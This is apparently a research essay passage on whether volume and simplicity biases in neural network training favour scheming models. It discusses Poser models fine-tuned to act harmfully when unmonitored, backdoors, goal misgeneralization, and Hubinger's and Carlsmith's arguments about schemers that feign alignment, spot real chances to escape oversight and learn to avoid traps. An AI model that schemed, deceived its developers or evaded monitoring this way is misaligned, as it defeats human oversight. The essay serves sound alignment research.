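### Networks trained to misbehave

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume might eventually help detect scheming. A model that reasons about whether to misbehave might be more complex than one that simply behaves well, and might change more when someone perturbs its weights. EleutherAI tested this on a set of language models from *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024).

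Clymer and colleagues had fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on about 1,200 examples each, all of which require a choice between a harmless action and a harmful one. Eighteen copies learned always to choose the harmless action. The other eighteen learned to choose the harmful one when they were unlikely to be caught. One, for instance, would sell data from customers' homes unless the scenario mentioned that the company monitored data access. Pairing each well-behaved model with each misbehaving one gives 324 pairs. The task is to identify the misbehaving model in each pair using only prompts that both models answer the same way. Adding random noise to the models' internal signals and checking which model shifted towards harmful answers identified the misbehaving one in 98% of pairs.

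EleutherAI added noise to the weights instead and measured how far each model's outputs moved. On average, the misbehaving models' outputs moved slightly less than those of the well-behaved models, which corresponds to a slightly larger local volume. The group had expected the opposite. The difference was too small to tell the models apart reliably. The two methods still disagreed when EleutherAI added noise only to the layer where Clymer and colleagues had added theirs.

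This result is weak evidence about schemers. The misbehaving models had direct training in when to misbehave, unlike the schemers in the counting argument. All 36 models also started from the same pretrained weights, so any difference in volume due to 1,200 examples could easily be too small to detect compared with the effect of everything else they know. But the result does count against the idea that hidden misbehaviour always comes with a smaller local volume.

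In a related test, EleutherAI tried using local volume to flag individual inputs that a model was handling unusually. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, treating inputs with a small local volume as suspicious scored 0.38. A more elaborate version scored 0.57, while the best method based on internal signals scored 0.76. The group then stopped working on local volume.

There is more research on backdoors, but it measures curvature. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, that makes a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues trained image classifiers with several kinds of backdoor and found that the loss curved more sharply around them than around clean classifiers. They attribute this to the network having to learn two sets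 of data at once. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), by contrast, most networks with backdoors were at relatively flat points when the loss was computed only on clean images, and the results for images with triggers varied between attacks. According to *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), a backdoor in a simple linear classifier only slightly increased the curvature with respect to the weights.

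The conflict may come partly from the choice of images, since Karim and colleagues calculated the loss on training data, which included the triggers. Even a consistent result would be weak evidence about volume, because the curvature measures in these studies depend mostly on the steepest directions, while volume depends on all of them, and the flat directions can contribute most. No one seems to have published measurements of the LLC in networks with backdoors or in models trained to deceive, and EleutherAI's test appears to be the only one of local volume.

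## What volume says about behaviour outside the training data

A schemer that does well in training differs from an aligned model only on inputs that training did not supply. The counting argument therefore needs a prediction about those inputs, and the posterior gives one. For a new input *x* and a possible output *y*,

*P*(*y*|*x*, *S*) = sum of *P*(*f*|*S*) over all functions *f* with *f*(*x*) = *y*

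This is the fraction of the volume fitting the training set *S* that gives the output *y* for *x*.

The threshold unit from earlier had two training examples, which required an output of 0 for (0,0) and for (1,0). Four functions fit these examples, and two of them output 1 for the unseen input (1,1). If all four functions are weighted equally, each output has a probability of 50%. If they are weighted by volume, the two functions that output 1 together take up 2/15 of the volume that fits the examples, so the unit outputs 0 with a probability of 13/15, or about 87%.

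Whether 0 is the right answer on (1,1) depends on what the developer wanted, and the training data are the same either way. The bias towards "always 0" is a great help if the developer wanted that function. But if the unit should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, the bias makes a mistake on (1,1) much more likely than a coin flip would.

### What measurements on training inputs leave out

A schemer and an aligned model can have exactly the same training loss, so no measure of how well their outputs fit the training data can distinguish them. Measures of volume can also fail to distinguish models that behave differently outside the training data. In the linear model from earlier, whose only training example was the input (1,0), *w*<sub>2</sub> can take any value without affecting the training loss. The settings *w*<sub>2</sub> = 5 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −5 lie in the same valley and have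 the same LLC, 1/2, but for the input (0,1), the first outputs 5 and the second outputs −5.

A schemer and an aligned model might also use different internal mechanisms for the training tasks. Their LLCs or local volumes could then differ even at the same loss, but those measurements alone wouldn't show which model was the schemer. In the image experiments, the poisoned network had the smaller basin in one comparison, and the more accurate network had it in another.

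Most studies of generalization test networks on new inputs from the same source as the training data, such as more handwritten digits from the same collection. A function that often errs on such inputs would probably have erred in training too. This is why the limit on the error of randomly drawn networks falls as the training set grows. Quintin Pope, who wrote the overfitting parody with Belrose, makes the same assumption in a review of research on SGD's biases. He suggests that flat regions generalize because they contain many slight variations on one behaviour. Some of these variations probably suit the test data, since the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

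This reasoning doesn't cover new kinds of input, which a network could get wrong every time even if it made no mistakes in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. It does very well on test images like those it was trained on, but only because it relies on where the shapes appear. When the test controls for location, it does no better than chance. Shape and location predicted the training labels equally well, so the network couldn't infer which one its designers meant it to use.

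If every training episode takes place under human oversight, a real chance to act without oversight is a new kind of input. A model's accuracy on more episodes like those in training is little evidence of what it would do with that chance.

### Colour versus shape

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studied which rule a network adopts when several fit the training data perfectly. The networks learned to sort pictures of simple objects into three classes. The objects varied in colour, shape, size and orientation, but in the training pictures these properties always changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. The test pictures combined the properties differently, so a network's answers showed which one it was using.

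Four properties with three values each give 81 combinations, and training includes only three of them. There are 3<sup>78</sup>, or about 10<sup>37</sup>, ways to assign classes to the other 78. All three types of network the group tested, including an image transformer, relied mainly on colour, whereas counting functions would make almost any pattern of answers as likely as any other. When the group scored the answers by colour, accuracy was close to 100%, and the ranking of the properties hardly changed over ten random starts.

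The group then looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn each property. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters couldn't fully learn orientation. This order closely matched the networks' preferences, which supports the idea that training favours the simplest rule that fits.

Scimeca and colleagues also concluded that colour solutions take up much more of parameter space than the others, but their evidence is indirect. They shifted the parameters of a trained network and retrained it. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even after large shifts, while networks that had used another property increasingly switched to colour as the shifts got larger. They also found a path of low-loss networks between a colour solution and an orientation solution, and networks along most of the path used colour. These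 tests measure the size of a shift and the length of a path, not volume, and the retraining results also depend on which solutions the training method reaches most easily.

The simplest rule may also be one that nobody has thought of. The group ran the same test on photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks tended to rely on ethnicity, but none of the three properties fully explained their accuracy on faces like those in training. The group suspected that the networks were also using an unlabelled cue.

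Reinforcement learning can produce a similar preference. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

"The agent prefers colour to shape" only roughly describes what it learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller version of the maze. An agent sees each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channel. Most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think some agents had learned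 to find the yellow line in the red channel and others in the green one. Given a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set their starting parameters and the mazes they trained on. In the picture experiment, by contrast, changing the starting parameters made little difference. Volume could explain both results. If one rule is far simpler than the alternatives, it should have most of the volume, and nearly every run should arrive at it. But looking for yellow in the red channel is about as simple as looking for it in the green channel, so the posterior would be split between those two rules. Nobody has measured the posterior for these agents, so this explanation is only a guess.

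Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare behaviours. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one of the competent agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single large model gets one draw from the distribution of possible behaviours, and can't afford to train hundreds more to find out whether that draw was typical.

### The CoinRun agent

The best-known example of an agent that learned the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Agents trained on enough levels played new ones almost perfectly. But the coin was at the far right there too, so the test couldn't show whether an agent had learned to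 reach the coin or just to go right.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million time steps, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

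Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was running towards by replacing the wall at the end of the level with one it could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right. A single network can therefore contain more than one substitute for the intended goal, which makes it harder to say which goal's volume to measure.

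The agent got much better at pursuing the coin in new places when the group placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. Randomizing more levels helped further. Similarly, Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

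This is evidence against the strict counting argument. An agent could have learned to fetch the coin only in levels that resembled those 2,000 and to run right in all others. There are astronomically many such patchwork policies and only one that always fetches the coin, so counting policies would predict a patchwork. The agents learned something much closer to the intended goal, which is what we would expect if each patchwork policy takes up far less volume because it needs extra parameters for its exceptions.

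Networks do sometimes learn patchworks, though. Pope describes an experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues in which networks learned a simple feature that classified most of the data correctly and then memorized the exceptions, even though a slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. Pope found that longer training didn't help, even after 2.5 million steps.

The number of informative examples an agent needs also varies. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner whether or not the cheese was there. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

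The solution in CoinRun worked because an agent that only ran right missed the coin in the altered levels and lost reward. A schemer would fetch the coin in those levels, since it behaves well whenever it believes it is in training. To distinguish it from an aligned model, developers would need training situations that it mistakes for real opportunities to misbehave. The CoinRun agent was unaware that it was in training, so the solution's success there doesn't show how easily developers could create such situations for a more capable model.

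### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

In the cases discussed so far, the simple rule and the intended one fit the training data equally well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that the problem may remain even when only the intended behaviour fits the data perfectly.

They imagine developers who describe the behaviour they want in thousands of pages of rules and examples. To follow all of it, a model would have to represent many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A cruder strategy that complies in most cases would need fewer effective parameters, so it could have a lower LLC. By the free-energy formula, the posterior could then favour the cruder strategy until there was enough data to outweigh its simplicity. With invented numbers, if learning all the exceptions raised the LLC by 1,000 and lowered the average loss by 0.001,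 outweighing that simplicity would take about 17 million examples.

As evidence that real training behaves this way, the group cites work by Liam Carroll and colleagues on transformers that infer a linear rule from examples. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated LLC and later settled on one with a higher estimate. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues found the same order in reinforcement learning (*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, 2026). They replaced the loss with regret, how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible, and proved that the LLC governs a corresponding posterior over policies. In a simple grid world, the agent's regret fell in sudden steps while its LLC rose.

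These results support the claim that training can pass through simpler solutions on its way to more accurate ones, but they don't show that the simpler solutions are worse for alignment. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the simpler solution generalized and the later, more complex one memorized, so stopping early would have helped. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present their argument as a proof of concept. It assumes that the solutions SGD tends to find change over training in the same way that the solutions the posterior gives most weight to change with more data.

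The argument applies most directly to a model that makes visible mistakes, such as one that ignores an awkward exception in its instructions. More data would eventually favour the accurate solution, and careful testing might reveal the mistakes sooner. A schemer that performs perfectly in training makes no such mistakes and has no extra loss, so more data would not count against it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a second concern, about patterns in the training data. Some strategies, such as acquiring resources, help with so many goals that a model might learn them thoroughly from ordinary data. A model might also learn that humans often make poor decisions, and come to sideline people without ever openly disagreeing with them. Both are plausible ways for a well-supported pattern to lead to unwanted behaviour, but the paper doesn't measure how much volume either would have.

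### What a bound on error assumes about new inputs

The usual theorems of singular learning theory assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derived a limit on error without this assumption. His method comes from algorithmic information theory, where similar limits apply to a learner that weighs up all computer programs.

Bushnaq's learner starts with a uniform distribution over a box in parameter space. It sees one input at a time, predicts a label of 0 or 1, learns the correct label and updates its posterior by Bayes' rule. Its error on an input is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a correct label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit. He compares the learner with any fixed parameter setting *w*\*. On average over the possible labels,

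total error over *N* inputs ≤ *C* + *N*ε + total error of *w*\*

*C* is −log<sub>2</sub> of the share of the box in which networks give nearly the same answers as *w*\*. The tolerance ε limits how far any answer's log-probability can differ from its value under *w*\*. If some parameter setting with a large volume predicts well everywhere, the learner's total error must be small, even if the inputs suddenly change from outdoor photographs to indoor ones.

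The same reasoning gives the total for the threshold unit, with its 27 equally likely settings and ε set to zero. Suppose the correct rule is to output 1 only when both inputs are 1. One setting computes this rule, so *C* is log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 4.755 bits, and the rule itself makes no errors.

| Inputs, in order | Correct output | Probability the learner gives it | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
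| (0,0), then (1,0) | 0 both times | 15/27 for the pair | 0.848 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2/15 | 2.907 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1.000 |

The errors add up to exactly 4.755 bits, and more than half of that comes from (1,1), where the learner gave the wrong answer 87% probability. The bound limits only the total error over all inputs, so much of it can fall on a single input, and that error could be the only one that matters for a model with one real chance to escape human control.

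The bound also assumes that the learner receives the correct label after every prediction. In the example, the learner rules out "always 0" only after finding out that (1,1) should give 1. A deployed model usually gets no such correction, and if it has already escaped, a correction may come too late. Until labels for the new kind of input arrive, the bound does not favour one continuation of the training data over another. If the correct rule had been to copy the second input, its volume would also have been 1/27 and the bound would have been the same.

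The bound also assumes that the labels come from one fixed process, which can be random, and it depends on which inputs are considered possible. A network counts towards the share in *C* only if it agrees with *w*\* on every possible input, whereas the LLC depends only on average loss over the training distribution. Leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as extremely bright images, can tighten the bound. But if developers left out real opportunities to escape, the bound would no longer cover the situations in which a schemer differs from an aligned model.

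Covering more inputs generally makes *C* larger. In another version of *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq expects *C* to be at least as large as the corresponding quantity for the training distribution, but he doesn't know how much larger it usually is. *C* could be so large that the bound is useless for a real network. For Pythia 31M, the local volume measured on only 20 passages of text corresponded to about 1.2 billion bits. That figure is probably too high, but a limit near it would allow about a billion predictions in which the correct answer got a probability of 50% or less.

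Bushnaq also hoped to connect volume in a network's parameter space to program length. In an earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, he thought that Bayesian learning with transformers might be equivalent to learning over all programs within some limit on computation. If so, one could estimate the volume of a behaviour on new inputs from the length of the shortest program for it. One commenter objected that program length is central to the older theory only because programs are countable, while network parameters vary continuously. Bushnaq now thinks the equivalence probably fails for networks in general. It might hold for designs that can simulate any program, but he hasn't managed to prove it even for transformers that write out their reasoning step by step, partly because parameters that a program doesn't need can still interfere with its computation.

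## Whether a schemer's unconstrained goal gives it more volume

A volume argument for scheming needs a reason why schemers would fill more of the region that fits the training data. The most prominent reason is that a schemer's goal hardly affects how it behaves in training. A schemer could therefore have almost any long-term goal, so the parameters that fix its goal could vary freely, which adds volume. In an aligned model, those parameters must take particular values because the model must have one particular goal.

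### Hubinger's simplicity argument

Hubinger makes a version of this argument in the half of *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that assumes low path dependence. He also assumes training situations so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. The CoinRun agent, which ran right instead of fetching the coin, would lose reward in such training.

He illustrates the three remaining kinds of model with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. A model like Jesus has the intended goal written out in its parameters. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to say. A model like Luther has a pointer to the part of its knowledge that describes what the developers want, and it takes that as its goal. Blaise Pascal,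 who represents the schemer, doesn't care about the Bible but obeys it to the letter to stay out of hell.

Hubinger treats each model as a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective, as he does in his later bit-counting example. All three models need roughly the same knowledge and ability to plan, so only their objectives differ in complexity. The first model's objective has to specify everything the developers want. The second model's objective needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every training situation. The schemer needs only some long-term objective, and the simplest one will do. As the intended goal gets more complex, the first two objectives take more bits to specify, but the schemer's doesn't. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favours schemers once the intended goal is complex enough.

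The talk compares the classes by counting the models in each and by comparing the simplest member of each, which Hubinger treats as a good approximation to the count. The two methods can give different answers. In the earlier example with 1,000-bit files, the aligned objective outweighed any single schemer's by 32 to 1, but all the schemers' objectives together outweighed it by about 1,000 to 1. A class's volume is the sum of its members' volumes, so only adding them up fully accounts for the freedom of a schemer's goal.

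### The odds in bits

Here is the argument in terms of volume.

1. Schemers and aligned models need the same world model and planning ability, which take up the same share of parameter space in both cases.
2. An aligned model's goal parameters must take particular values. A random draw gives them those values with probability 2<sup>−*a*</sup>.
3. A schemer's goal parameters can take almost any values, but a schemer needs some things that an aligned model doesn't, such as reasoning about why it should behave well for now. A random draw provides these with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.
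4. The shared factors cancel, so the odds of a schemer against an aligned model are 2<sup>−*k*</sup>/2<sup>−*a*</sup>, or

2<sup>*a* − *k*</sup> to 1

Suppose only 50 bits of a network's parameters matter for this comparison. Twenty of them hold the goal, and the other 30 can hold the schemer's extra reasoning. An aligned model needs all 20 goal bits to be right, but the other 30 can be anything, so *a* is 20.

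| Bits the schemer's extra reasoning needs (*k*) | Settings that give an aligned model | Settings that give a schemer | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2<sup>30</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> | 256 to 1 |
| 30 | 2<sup>30</sup> | 2<sup>20</sup> | 1 to 1,024 |

An aligned model has free parameters too, because it doesn't use the ones that would hold a schemer's extra reasoning. So someone making the counting argument has to show that the intended goal constrains the parameters more than scheming does, not just that a schemer's goal is unconstrained.

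The free-energy formula from singular learning theory gives a rough estimate of how much each constraint reduces the volume. Fixing a parameter whose errors raise the loss quadratically reduces it by about ½ log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits with *n* training examples, or about 10 bits with a million. An *a* of 20 would then correspond to two parameters. If the intended goal fixed four parameters and the schemer's reasoning fixed six, the odds would be about a million to one against a schemer. Swapping those numbers would reverse the odds.

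No one has measured *a* or *k*. Hubinger described alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that training favours schemers by that many bits. If the number is 10, he thought a fairly simple measure might overcome it, but 10,000 might require fundamentally different training methods. He didn't know which was closer. A commenter asked how much his estimates would change if training exerted two or four times as much pressure against deception. Hubinger replied that this was only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction.

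If the gap is likely to be large, its sign matters far more than its exact size. Suppose someone thinks that *a* − *k* is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100. In about 93% of cases, *a* and *k* differ by more than seven bits, so the odds favor one outcome by more than 128 to 1. Even the hundredfold correction for SGD suggested by the digit experiment would not reverse those odds, if it applied here. This person's probability of getting a schemer instead of an aligned model is then roughly their probability that *a* is greater than *k*, which is 50%. The formula converts a difference in bits into odds, but it provides no evidence about whether *a* or *k* is larger.

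### Whether networks have separate goal parameters

The argument needs parameters that change a model's goal without changing its capabilities. Carlsmith doubts that real networks separate the two so neatly. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is stored in one place and a general planner pursues it, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of heuristics, habits of attention and local preferences. In a messy network, changing the parameters that affect the goal would probably also change how well the model does its tasks. That would raise the training loss, so those parameters would not be free to vary.

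Some evidence supports the messy picture. In the CoinRun agent, the part that estimated future reward assigned a high value to the wall, while the part that chose actions moved the agent right, so the agent had no single goal to locate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as a character that a language model learned to simulate and that later training refined. Such a character is also quite different from a planner with a separate slot for its goal.

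Hubinger says he doesn't necessarily expect real models to have his three parts, but he thinks the conclusions will generalize. They could, because the volume argument can work without a goal slot if parameter space has enough directions along which a schemer's long-term goal changes while its behaviour in training stays the same. Large networks have many flat directions, and some might be of this kind. But most could have nothing to do with goals, and aligned models have flat directions too. The relevant ones would be hard to find, because a change in a schemer's goal is assumed not to affect its behaviour on the training data.

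A messy network could also put a schemer at a disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that a schemer's extra reasoning might need its own parameters, in which case Hubinger's assumption that only the objectives differ would be wrong. He also suggests that a model with many task-specific tastes and habits might do better than one that works out how to behave from an unrelated goal. He imagines two equally capable people spending a million years stacking bricks, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get money to make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first, though he calls this argument more speculative than the others.

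### Whether both models must locate the intended goal

A commenter on Hubinger's talk argued that a schemer loses most of its advantage because it can only behave well in training by planning to satisfy the training objective. Its world model must therefore contain a full description of that objective and some way of referring to it. An aligned model with the same world model could use the same reference as its goal. The two goals would then be about equally simple, since each would only refer to something the model already represents.

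The discussion continued under *Sticky goals*, a 2022 post in which Hubinger proposed experiments on how training changes a model's goals. Hubinger replied that an aligned model needs the pointer in its weights, because the pointer makes it aligned, whereas a schemer needs it only in its activations, the temporary signals a network computes for each input. A schemer can work out what training rewards whenever it needs to, using knowledge any capable model has.

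The commenter answered that if a schemer has a reliable procedure for working out what training rewards, an aligned model can have the same procedure and adopt what it finds as its goal. "Do what the training process incentivizes" didn't seem to the commenter any more complex than an arbitrary long-term goal. This reply is incomplete, because a model with that goal is aligned only if training rewards exactly what the developers intended. Otherwise, the model might just be pursuing reward.

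After talking to Hubinger, the commenter accepted his position, but only under strong assumptions. Path dependence had to be low, simplicity had to be the only bias, and the world model had to be very simple, perhaps just a model of physics. The network would then have to work out nearly everything else at run time. It wouldn't store a concept of what its developers want, so an aligned model couldn't point to that concept and would have to store the whole objective itself.

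Current language models seem quite different. Carlsmith notes that they already represent many human concepts, plausibly including honesty and helpfulness. If those concepts are in the weights anyway, *a* only has to cover what it takes to make the right concept the model's goal, rather than the full complexity of human values.

That could still take a lot of detail if there are many similar concepts to choose from. Hubinger compares the problem to a duckling that has to learn to care about its mother. "The first thing you see" is a simple pointer, but it fails if a human raises the duckling. A model might likewise point to whatever a particular person says or a particular computer stores, but each of these pointers would fail in some training situation. The schemer avoids the problem because it changes its behaviour as soon as it learns that training rewards something slightly different.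 This is Hubinger's best reply to the commenter, and it implies that *a* depends less on how complicated human values are than on how many concepts resemble the intended one closely enough to need ruling out.

### How many goals would lead to scheming

The phrase "almost any long-term goal" still contains a constraint, since the goal must be long-term. The commenter doubted that training could easily turn a model's existing goals into long-term ones. The model must be able to plan that far ahead, and some goals don't make sense without a deadline. For example, a habit of wrapping up a task so that a human can see the result applies only near the end of an episode, and it isn't clear what pursuing it for all time would mean.

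Having a long time horizon isn't sufficient either. Carlsmith lists several other conditions:

- The goal must be ambitious enough for power to be worth waiting for.
- The model must expect a good enough chance of getting that power in time.
- The model must not have other desires that it would rather satisfy now.

If a fraction *q* of all settings of the goal parameters would lead a capable model to scheme, this adds log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits to *k*.

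| Share of goal settings that lead to scheming (*q*) | Bits added to *k* |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 4,096 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |

With a *q* of 1 in 4,096, this requirement alone would account for the *k* of 12 in the first example. A *q* of one in a million would cancel an *a* of 20. But if specifying the intended goal took hundreds of bits, schemers could be very rare among possible goals and still have far more volume. The objection is therefore strongest if the intended goal takes few bits to specify.

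A freely varying goal may also undermine a schemer's reason to behave well, which in the usual story is partly to stop training from changing its goal. Hubinger says that once a model is scheming, its performance no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so nothing in SGD pushes that goal to change except regularization, a penalty that typically pushes weights towards smaller values. But then nothing in training keeps the goal fixed either. Carlsmith, who credits the objection to Katja Grace, says the goal might "float around" among the many goals that lead to scheming.

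Suppose a schemer wants paperclips but expects regularization and SGD noise to change this goal to staples by the end of training. Behaving well now would do little to produce paperclips, so it may as well pursue them immediately, and it would then lose reward. In this case, the flat directions that give schemers their volume would remove the incentive that keeps them in the low-loss region. How much this matters depends on how far goals drift during the rest of training, which nobody knows.

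Models with different goals might get around the problem by cooperating, so that each expects to gain something even if its own goal changes. A model might also care about its own survival, or about AI systems gaining power, whatever their values turn out to be. Carlsmith points out that this last possibility requires much more specific goals. In terms of bits, this requirement lowers *q* and raises *k*.

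One of Hubinger's proposed experiments would test whether a goal survives training that makes it useful only as a means. Developers train an agent to build diamond houses in one part of Minecraft. They then lock it out of that area and reward it for collecting diamonds, with unrewarded periods in between when it can do as it likes. If it goes back to building houses in those periods, the old goal has survived. One commenter was willing to bet ten to one that the agent mostly wouldn't go back to building. Another expected the test to fail because such an agent wouldn't be good enough at reasoning about means and ends. A positive result would show that goals can persist under SGD, but it wouldn't measure their volume in parameter space.

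Carlsmith also asks what goals schemers should have if simplicity decides the outcome. SGD should then produce the simplest long-term goal, whatever the training task. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", a model trained to collect gold coins could end up caring only about hydrogen, which he finds hard to believe. One could reply that goals related to training are simpler for a model to adopt, but this would also make the intended goal simpler, since it is the one most closely related to training. If no single goal has most of the volume, the volume argument instead implies that schemers from separate training runs should have many unrelated goals. That seems just as strange if one expects a model's goals to come from what it did in training.

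### Carlsmith's estimate of the simplicity gain

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but he thinks the difference is tiny. In a deliberately generous estimate, he supposes that a language model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes a million parameters. If a schemer's goal needed only one parameter, leaving honesty out of its goal would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the total.

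The true saving should be much smaller. The schemer needs the concept of honesty in its world model anyway, so only the pointers differ. Carlsmith imagines a database in which simpler concepts have lower numbers. If the intended goal is at location 12,634 and some goals that lead to scheming are among the first 100, the schemer needs a shorter address. Writing 12,634 takes 14 bits, while any number up to 100 takes at most seven. He isn't convinced that concepts that are simple to represent are also simple to point to, and he doesn't want to rely heavily on the database analogy.

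For an upper limit, he supposes that the world model contains 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a quadrillion, so a 50-bit address is enough to identify any of them. If each bit takes one parameter and the intended goal has an address of about average length, a schemer would save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. He finds the simplicity argument quite a bit less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the gain seems so small.

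Whether 50 parameters is a small saving depends on why simplicity matters. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other tasks, which raises the reward. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly help with that. The effect on volume, however, doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the network. If 50 bits can take any value instead of one particular value, the volume is 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) times larger.

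Carlsmith's estimate therefore limits the volume argument without refuting it. If *a* is at most 50, schemers have more volume only if everything else they need uses fewer than 50 bits. That includes a goal of the right kind and any extra machinery for deciding when to behave well.

### Whether extra reasoning costs volume

Hubinger agrees that schemers have a speed disadvantage. An aligned model can pursue its goal directly, whereas a schemer first has to work out that behaving well now will help it get what it wants later. Carlsmith tries to compare this disadvantage with the benefit of a simpler goal. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten steps, and the model can't start its task until it has finished them, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Even if the simpler goal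 saves a million parameters, which is a generous estimate, that is only 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter network. He thinks the extra reasoning probably outweighs the savings from the simpler goal.

He calls this a very rough calculation. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion in memory instead of repeating the reasoning. If the network stored the conclusion in its weights, scheming would take less time but more bits.

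The two percentages can't be converted directly into volume. A standard feedforward network performs the same number of operations at every parameter setting, and the initialization distribution doesn't give more probability to settings that reach an answer early. Extra reasoning reduces volume only if it places more conditions on the weights or makes the network worse at its task.

Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about how many additional conditions there are. In his replies under *Sticky goals*, Hubinger argues that a schemer needs no extra complexity to work out that it should deceive, because any general planner with a long-term goal would reach that conclusion. Carlsmith agrees that this initial decision may be easy, but he expects recognizing a real opportunity to escape to be harder, since developers are monitoring the model closely and setting traps. A planner good enough for the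 training tasks might already be able to do this, which would require almost no additional bits. If it needed a special circuit, *k* could easily be larger than 50.

A very small drop in performance can matter when there is a lot of data. The posterior multiplies a solution's weight by e<sup>−*nL*</sup>, so an average increase in loss of one millionth of a nat over ten million examples divides that weight by e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 (roughly 14 bits). A schemer with 256 times the volume of an aligned model would then have only about 1/86 of its posterior weight. The volume argument therefore requires schemers to perform almost exactly as well as aligned models, which is a stricter condition than looking good to a human.

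Developers could try to increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making traps harder to recognize. Hubinger doubts that favouring speed would be practical. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest model that could fit the training data perfectly did worst on new data. He concludes that simple algorithms do better on real-world data, even if they are slow, so forcing models to be fast would make them generalize badly. But model size is an imperfect stand-in for speed, because a smaller network also has fewer parameters to store what it learns.

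He is also pessimistic about traps. If a schemer falls for one and developers train against what it did, he expects the training to make it more cautious without changing its goal, since this is the smaller change. He thinks requiring a model to write out its reasoning helps only slightly. He guesses it would remove about two bits of a schemer's lead, because a schemer whose reasoning looks innocent is only a little more complex than one that openly plans to deceive.

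### The behavioural selection model

A more recent version of the free-goal claim appears in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to a December 2025 post by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris. The model predicts an AI system's motivations by asking which patterns of thought lead to behaviour that training rewards, and so survive into deployment. The post describes three kinds of pattern that would do so:

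- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence as a means to an "almost-arbitrary long-term goal".
- Kludges have a collection of goals that happen to fit the training tasks, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the known tests.

If there is one best way to behave in training, the optimal versions of all three behave that way. Selection on behaviour therefore can't explain why training would produce one rather than another. The explanation has to be something else, such as volume or the path that SGD takes.

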